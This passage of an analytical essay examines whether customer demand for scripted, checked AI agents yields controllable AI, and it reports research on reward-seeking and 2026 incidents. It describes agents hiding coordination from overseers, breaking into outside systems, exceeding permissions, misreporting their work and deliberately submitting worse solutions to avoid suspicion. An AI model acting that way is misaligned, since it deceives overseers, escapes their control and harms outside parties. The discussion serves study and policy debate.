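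Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, tested scripting on a different job, translating old business programs into a modern language. In one version of their system, code fixed the order of translating, checking and testing, while in the other the model chose each next step. Both versions used the same models, instructions and tools, and the researchers ran each translation many times.

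| Model | Control | Average share of outputs correct | Share correct in a bad run (5th percentile) | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| | Model | 95.8% | 94.1% | 90.6% |

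Lwin and Kumar emphasise that fixed control improved bad runs, but it did so by one percentage point at most. Model control produced a fully working program more often with all three models, so a buyer who needs working programs might well prefer it. The stronger argument for fixed control is that it used as little as two-sevenths of the text processing that model control needed for each successful translation.

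### Restricting output to a grammar

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and the surrounding software picks one. A *formal grammar* is a set of rules that defines exactly which texts are valid. To enforce a grammar, the software rules out every token that would break it, then picks from the rest.

Suppose a refund form accepts only "late", "missing" or "cold" as the reason. The model gives "sorry" a probability of 70 percent, "late" 20 percent and "cold" 10 percent. The software removes "sorry" and rescales the others to 67 percent for "late" and 33 percent for "cold", so the refund program always receives a reason it accepts.

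This guarantees a valid form, provided the model doesn't reach its length limit halfway through, but the form could still be wrong about whether the dinner was late. It can also hide a warning, because the model might otherwise have written "sorry, this order isn't eligible". A well-designed form includes an option such as "unable to decide" for these cases.

### Making repeated runs identical

Software that always picks the most probable token can still give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, showed this with a large open model. Researchers asked the model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All of the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace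 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one ranks higher, and every later token depends on that choice. Whether the server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input, as Lee argued about systems in general. It gives the same answers when it gets the same set of requests from all its users, but a single customer can't see or control the other customers' requests.

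The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same. This slowed the system. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the method.

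Identical runs help an investigator reproduce a failure, as long as the model, hardware and software versions haven't changed. For an agent, the outside data must be the same too. For example, if an order database has changed since the original run, the agent may take different steps.

Repeatability does not let a company predict how an agent will respond to a reworded request. The company might test "cancel my subscription" a thousand times and get the same correct result each time, but the agent may do something else when a customer writes "end my plan."

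### Checking actions before they run

A company can also let the model propose any action and have a separate program check each one. The checker compares the action with written rules, such as "no refund above the price of the order", and either lets it run or sends it back with an explanation. The security kernels of the 1980s worked on the same principle.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, compared several kinds of check on simulated customer service, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, company policy forbade what the customer wanted. In the other 26, the agent had to make a permitted change correctly. The agent attempted each task four times:

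| | No check | Coded check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests handled correctly | 86.5% | 96.9% |
| Permitted changes completed | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| Average success on all tasks | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Tasks completed correctly all four times | 46.0% | 52.0% |

The coded check prevented most of the forbidden changes but also halved the number of permitted ones. Average success fell, but the agent completed more tasks correctly in all four attempts. The check would therefore have suited someone who needed the agent to be right every time, but not someone choosing by average success.

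If the agent has no way around the checker, no action that breaks the coded rules can run. That guarantee is only as good as the rules and the facts the checker relies on. It also covers only actions. For example, a telephone company's agent may spend most of a conversation telling a customer which settings to change on a phone. If the agent skips a diagnostic step, the checker has no proposed action to block.

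Kang and colleagues therefore built a second checker for whole procedures. It turns the company's policy into a flowchart. Before each reply, a separate language model locates the conversation on the chart and gives the agent the next step. Across airline, retail and telephone tasks, the share the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 percent, and on the telephone tasks alone it rose from 19 to 61 percent. The checker relies on a language model, so it can make mistakes. Its output is also only advisory, so an agent can make a rejected change by immediately trying it again.

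### Do agents become more consistent as models improve?

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline service tasks five times. They also reworded the requests and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded a request. The newest models were only modestly better at handling rewording.

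Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also contribute. A weak model that fails a hard task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while a better model that succeeds in two of the five gets (2 × 0.4 − 1)² = 0.04. A model's consistency score can therefore fall as it gets better at a task and recover only when it succeeds nearly every time.

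Some measures did improve. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and the most capable models broke the fewest rules. On the airline tasks, models most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, the decision that Salesforce's training example leaves to the model.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and stronger models have come out since. But its approach is spreading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms set a minimum for each measure before testing begins and not merge the results into one score. An agent with a high success rate could then still fail for breaking rules too often.

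### Will better models make scripts unnecessary?

Dennis and colleagues think they already have, at least for conversations that follow a set procedure. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the whole procedure in its instructions and let it manage the conversation. They then compared it with the same model under LangGraph, a popular tool that gives the model instructions for one step at a time. Another copy of the model graded 200 conversations of each kind for each task:

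| Task | Failures with the whole procedure | Failures with LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom technical support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

GPT-4.1, a different company's model, regraded the conversations and also rated the simpler design higher on most measures. That design cost 30 to 40 percent more per conversation because its model processed the whole procedure again for every reply.

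This is good evidence against splitting a conversation into fragments, but weaker evidence against using code to choose the next step. The LangGraph version had the model make that choice at every branch, and a wrong answer could make it skip a whole phase. In Agent Script, code can make the choice instead.

Kang and colleagues also got a very different result when they put their flowchart into the agent's own instructions. On a smaller set of telephone tasks, the share the agent completed correctly all four times rose only from 25 percent to 33 percent, compared with 68 percent with the separate checker. On retail tasks, it fell from 58 percent to 35 percent. They counted a task as a success only if the customer database ended up in the right state, whereas Dennis and colleagues graded the conversation, which can go smoothly even when the agent changes the wrong order.

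Better models reduce the benefit of scripting. If a model gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, it completes all twenty steps in 90 percent of cases, and scripting twelve of the steps raises that to 96 percent. The improvement is 6 percentage points, compared with 30 at the earlier success rate. That improvement would matter a great deal for bank transfers but very little for restaurant recommendations.

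Salesforce expects to loosen its scripts. Its paper *The “Intern” in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns, who need detailed instructions until they have proved themselves. The company has also found that rules can be too rigid. When its own support agent began recommending competitors' software, staff told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to the tools they already used. Staff replaced the rule with a general instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce, and Salesforce says this worked.

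Better models also make scripts easier to write. Salesforce's *Agentforce Example* explains how to have an AI coding agent write the script from a plain-English description. *Compiled AI* (2026) has a model write the program for a whole process once. After testing, the program runs as ordinary code. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) starts with an agent that works freely, then turns the sequences of steps that succeed into fixed programs. In its system, a task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when an agent runs it and none when the finished program does.

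Companies will therefore probably drop the scripts that steer ordinary conversation and keep the ones that check identity and limit payments. The identity and payment scripts are short, cheap to run and easy for an auditor to read, however capable the model is.

### Models built to be interpretable

Scripts, grammars and checkers all leave the inside of the model unchanged. Some researchers have instead tried to design language models whose workings people can follow, much as lenders do when they constrain a credit model.

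In 2023 Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford introduced Backpack, a design that gives each word a fixed set of "senses". It predicts the next word by adding up the senses of the words so far, with some counting more than others. An engineer can see how much each sense contributed and turn one down, for example if it makes the model treat a nurse as a woman by default. Backpack needed 170 million adjustable numbers to match an ordinary model with 124 million. An ordinary neural network still sets how much each sense counts, so part of the calculation remains hard to explain.

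Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a stricter approach in 2025. They trained small models in which almost all the connections between neurons were zero, so that they could trace the few that remained. For instance, they could follow how a model chose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. They estimate that such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability.

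Equifax's constrained credit model lost far less, but its rules had to cover only 30 inputs. Nobody can write similar rules for every word a customer might use.

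## Would the predictability customers buy make AI easier to control?

Scripts and checkers help a company foresee what its own agent will do. Control also requires that the people responsible for a system be able to limit, correct or stop it, even when the customer has no complaint. Several writers have argued that buyers' ordinary preferences will lead to controllable AI anyway, while others expect competition to make AI less controllable.

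### The case for bounded systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected developers to get the abilities of a superintelligent AI from a large collection of AI services. People who worried about superintelligence had pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service, for example, takes a document, returns a translation and stops. Some services would design new ones, so the collection could learn to do any job without any part of it having a long-term goal. Companies would still build agents, but only as products for particular purposes.

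Drexler also thought that competition gave people little reason to hand their most important decisions over to AI. Suppose AI services take a week to design a factory and offer the managers three plans. If the managers take a day to choose, keeping control adds one day to the project. Steering a car is different, because a person could not approve each turn in time.

Conjecture, a London AI company, wanted to change the systems themselves. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set the goal of "predictably boundable systems" that reason in steps a person can follow. Conjecture says it later planned to train language models for specific tasks, use them sparingly and combine them with other components into reliable workflows. A system for valuing houses might look up recent sales, adjust them for size, and use a language model only to read the surveyor's notes. If a valuation was wrong, an engineer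 could find the step that caused it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on buyers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, because organisations have to learn where it fails before they can depend on it. They think poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be worth buying, though they also want regulation. One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. The example also weakens their argument, because hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool before outside researchers measured how badly it worked.

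### Why competition may favour agents

The writer Gwern Branwen made the opposing argument in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only gives information, and people decide what to do with it. Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents.

One reason is speed. Suppose a job needs 60 decisions and an AI agent takes a minute over each, so it finishes in an hour. If a person spends five minutes approving each decision, the job takes six hours, and a rival who skips the approvals finishes five hours earlier.

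The other reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn and think. An agent can pick which examples to study, decide how long to work on a problem and look up what it doesn't know, so even a customer who only wanted answers would get better ones from an agent. If that is right, buyers who chose bounded systems for their predictability would give up intelligence as well as time, which is far more than lenders gave up by using constrained credit models.

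Drexler's managers approve one finished plan, while the person in the 60-decision example approves every step. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when people need to intervene. Approving only the result takes little effort if people can judge it, as GitHub's engineers could with the help of good tests.

### How the predictions have turned out

Branwen's prediction about models has held up well. Early language models learned mainly by predicting text, which made them closer to tools, but users soon connected them to other software. Developers have since added a lot of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Vendors now sell agents that can work for hours. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, attributes this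 partly to demand, since users want agents and selling them makes business sense.

Drexler's picture fits the products better than the models. The scripted agents that many companies use do bounded jobs and then stop. But scripts for refunds and insurance claims may use the same general model, whereas Conjecture wanted specialised components. Conjecture had seen this difficulty from the beginning, complaining in its 2023 proposal that most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. By December 2024 it was calling its idea "cognitive software", according to a copy of its site on Longterm Wiki.

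Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looks right for lending and aviation, where buyers and authorities have been slow to accept generative AI. Software companies have moved much faster because their mistakes are usually easy to find and undo, as long as the mistakes stay inside the company. But an agent bought for routine programming can do serious damage elsewhere if it has internet access.

### Harm to people who are not customers

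In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project. In October the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm had resulted. The project's maintainer had not bought the model and had no way to refuse it.

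A customer who counts only its own losses will buy too little protection against this sort of accident. Suppose a company could spend $50,000 a year on tighter controls for its agent. Without them, there is a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that costs the company $1 million and outsiders $19 million. The expected benefits of the controls are:

- for the company, 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000;
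- for everyone together, 0.01 × $20 million = $200,000.

The controls are worth four times their price, but the company would lose $40,000 a year by buying them.

Lawmakers could close the gap by making someone pay for the outsiders' losses. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Holding developers liable is sensible because they can change the model, although the customer often decides what the agent may access.

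Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the responsible company owns. If the company in the example had only $3 million to lose, full liability would raise its expected benefit from the controls to just $30,000, so it still wouldn't buy them. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less for well-controlled agents, but many would now rather exclude AI altogether. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should award extra damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for that risk while they still had the money. But courts would need a reasonable estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and nobody has a good method for making one.

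Customers and outsiders also share some interests. A rule that stops an agent from using passwords it wasn't given protects the customer's files as well as a stranger's. Many companies use the same free software, so an agent that damages one project can harm thousands of businesses, perhaps including the one that runs it. But the interests of customers and outsiders can also conflict. If a concert site allows four tickets per person, a customer may be delighted with an agent that buys ten.

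### Models that learn to please a grader

Customers can reward only what they can see. Suppose two agents each finish 85 of 100 tasks. One reports its 15 failures, and the other reports that it finished all 100 tasks. If the customer's checks catch one false report in five, the customer finds three failures and thinks the dishonest agent finished 97 tasks. A buyer comparing the two on apparent success would choose the dishonest one.

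Training can create the same problem, because a model gets the same score whether it does what its developers intended or works out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, nobody can tell the difference from the model's behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. One version of the experiment used quotation marks in computer code, where single and double marks work equally well:

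1. Have a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and blog posts. Half describe a grader that prefers single marks, and half describe OpenAI leaders who prefer double marks.
2. Write a matching collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each collection.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use single marks.

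If the first copy uses single marks in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the model leans towards the grader by 50 percentage points. A model that followed its developers would lean the other way.

The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. They set the grader's preference against someone else's because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that was trying to serve its users would therefore also have followed the grader.

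To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

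The team then examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided more strongly with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. The model's choices between other parties, such as users and leaders, changed much less.

A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

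| | Believes the grader rewards finished tasks | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times higher when the model believed that the grader wanted finished tasks:

(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68.

Early in training they were only about twice as high. The late version had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted results. The larger change came from believing that the grader wanted honesty, which made it mostly honest. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report to a regulator, the late version again responded much more than the early one to what it believed the grader wanted.

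Models that learn to cheat seem to become more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. On one style choice, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

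The evidence that a model sides with its grader more as training goes on comes only from the o3 run, mostly from short tasks, and the team tested versions of o3 that no customer bought. Safety training might have made the model more honest, or it might have taught the model that graders were now checking for honesty. Both would look the same in a test, but in the second case the honesty could fail when the model thought nobody was checking.

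Some models on sale have shown related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. They also cite an Anthropic report on a model that obtained a task's answers without permission and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

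Customers have some protection, since many mistakes eventually come to light. A company that finds false reports in last year's work may change vendors, and a software company can write tests that its agent never sees. Buyers could also ask for evidence about how a model was trained. The method that Højmark and colleagues developed might warn developers during training, but it isn't yet good enough to certify a model. It needed a lot of adjustment to work, so a reassuring result on a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted the documents.

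### A script leaves the model as it was

A bank can put a model inside a strict script while another customer gives the same model a password and full internet access. The bank's spending on the script does nothing to restrain the other customer's agent. The next version of the model might also try to exceed its instructions more often, and the bank might never notice because the script would block the attempts.

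Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that control can come from outside the model. Engineers have long given programs only the permissions they need and added ways to stop them, and these measures work regardless of how the program works inside. For example, a software partition on an aircraft keeps a fault in one program from reaching the displays, even though the program itself is still faulty.

That comparison holds only while the model can't break out. Designers of aircraft partitions mainly had to contain mistakes, whereas DEC's engineers designed their secure kernel on the assumption that an intruder might control the software inside. A model that is good at hacking needs the stronger kind of barrier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal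 hacking tests. OpenAI responded by tightening the test environments, network access and permissions in its research systems. Government agencies seldom bought systems as strong as DEC's kernel, even to protect military secrets, so ordinary companies seem unlikely to pay for similar protection around an agent that handles refunds.

Demand for scripts can still improve control. It funds permission systems, logs and checkers that other customers can adopt cheaply. Vendors also learn from it that customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions. Writing a script for every situation is expensive, so many customers would prefer a model that stops and asks, and vendors can provide that only by changing the model.

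### Models that only their developers use

Customers have no influence over models that developers haven't offered for sale. Developers use their strongest models for their own research, often months before release. The most serious incident in the summer of 2026 began inside OpenAI, whose agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. OpenAI had been monitoring only what it considered its riskiest work.

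OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI did not name, that also had a key role. A customer boycott of every OpenAI product on sale would have had no direct effect on the unreleased model.

A developer is also a customer of its own models, and it has good reason to want predictable ones. Agents that secretly coordinate may spoil experiments, waste computing time or steal from the company. OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks after the attack, a long delay for a company in a race. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says OpenAI now monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning, and can block a model from internal use if it fails an alignment evaluation. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research,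 internal use and release to customers.

OpenAI took these measures after an attack on another company, so its own interest had not been enough to make it act in time. OpenAI is also judging its own work. A developer that is behind its rivals may decide that a fast, slightly unruly research agent is worth the risk, and most of the people a serious accident would harm have no say in that decision.

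Outside customers could use whatever leverage they have over the vendor as a whole. Large clothing retailers inspect their suppliers' factories, and a bank could similarly refuse to buy from an AI company that didn't let outsiders examine its internal monitoring. As in the historical cases, this would probably work only if the buyers made up a large share of the vendor's sales.

Laws address internal use more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. OpenAI (2026) says its safety practices follow this law, among others. A bill in the US Congress would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The article also says the European Union gained powers in August to inspect models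 due for release in Europe, keep them off the market and fine their makers. Those powers do little to control models that a company never plans to release.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

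NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) said OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Zeff reported that OpenAI would focus on making future models safer. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a vendor will hold back a more capable model when it strays from authorised tasks. It is stronger evidence than a promise, since OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because customers had plenty of other new models to buy and a better one followed within about two months. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,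 and accessed apps*). The choice would have been harder for a vendor with nothing else to sell.

It is less clear that customers influenced this. They had never been able to buy GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had no lost sales to react to. According to Zeff and NPR, Jain's explanation concerned internal tests and the company's own standards.

OpenAI also faced other pressures. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack on an outside company would have worried investors.

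Still, both faults would have annoyed customers. A company that pays for a finished task wants to know whether the agent finished it, and one that restricts an agent's access wants the agent to respect the restriction. OpenAI sells to many such companies and may have expected complaints, in which case customers influenced the decision without doing anything.

OpenAI's possible motives would have led to different behaviour. If it was mainly worried about complaints, it could have offered the model to customers who run agents in sealed environments, where straying does little harm, and its own staff could have kept using it. If it was mainly worried about control, it should have restricted internal use as well. A future case would be more informative if the misbehaviour helped customers, as with the agent that buys ten concert tickets, because a vendor that held back a model for that reason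 would be giving up sales to protect other people.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one making it. Rivals may choose differently. Axios reported that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. OpenAI now says it will argue for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop. Such standards would matter most when a model is profitable, popular with customers and dangerous to everyone else, because then no buyer has a reason to object.
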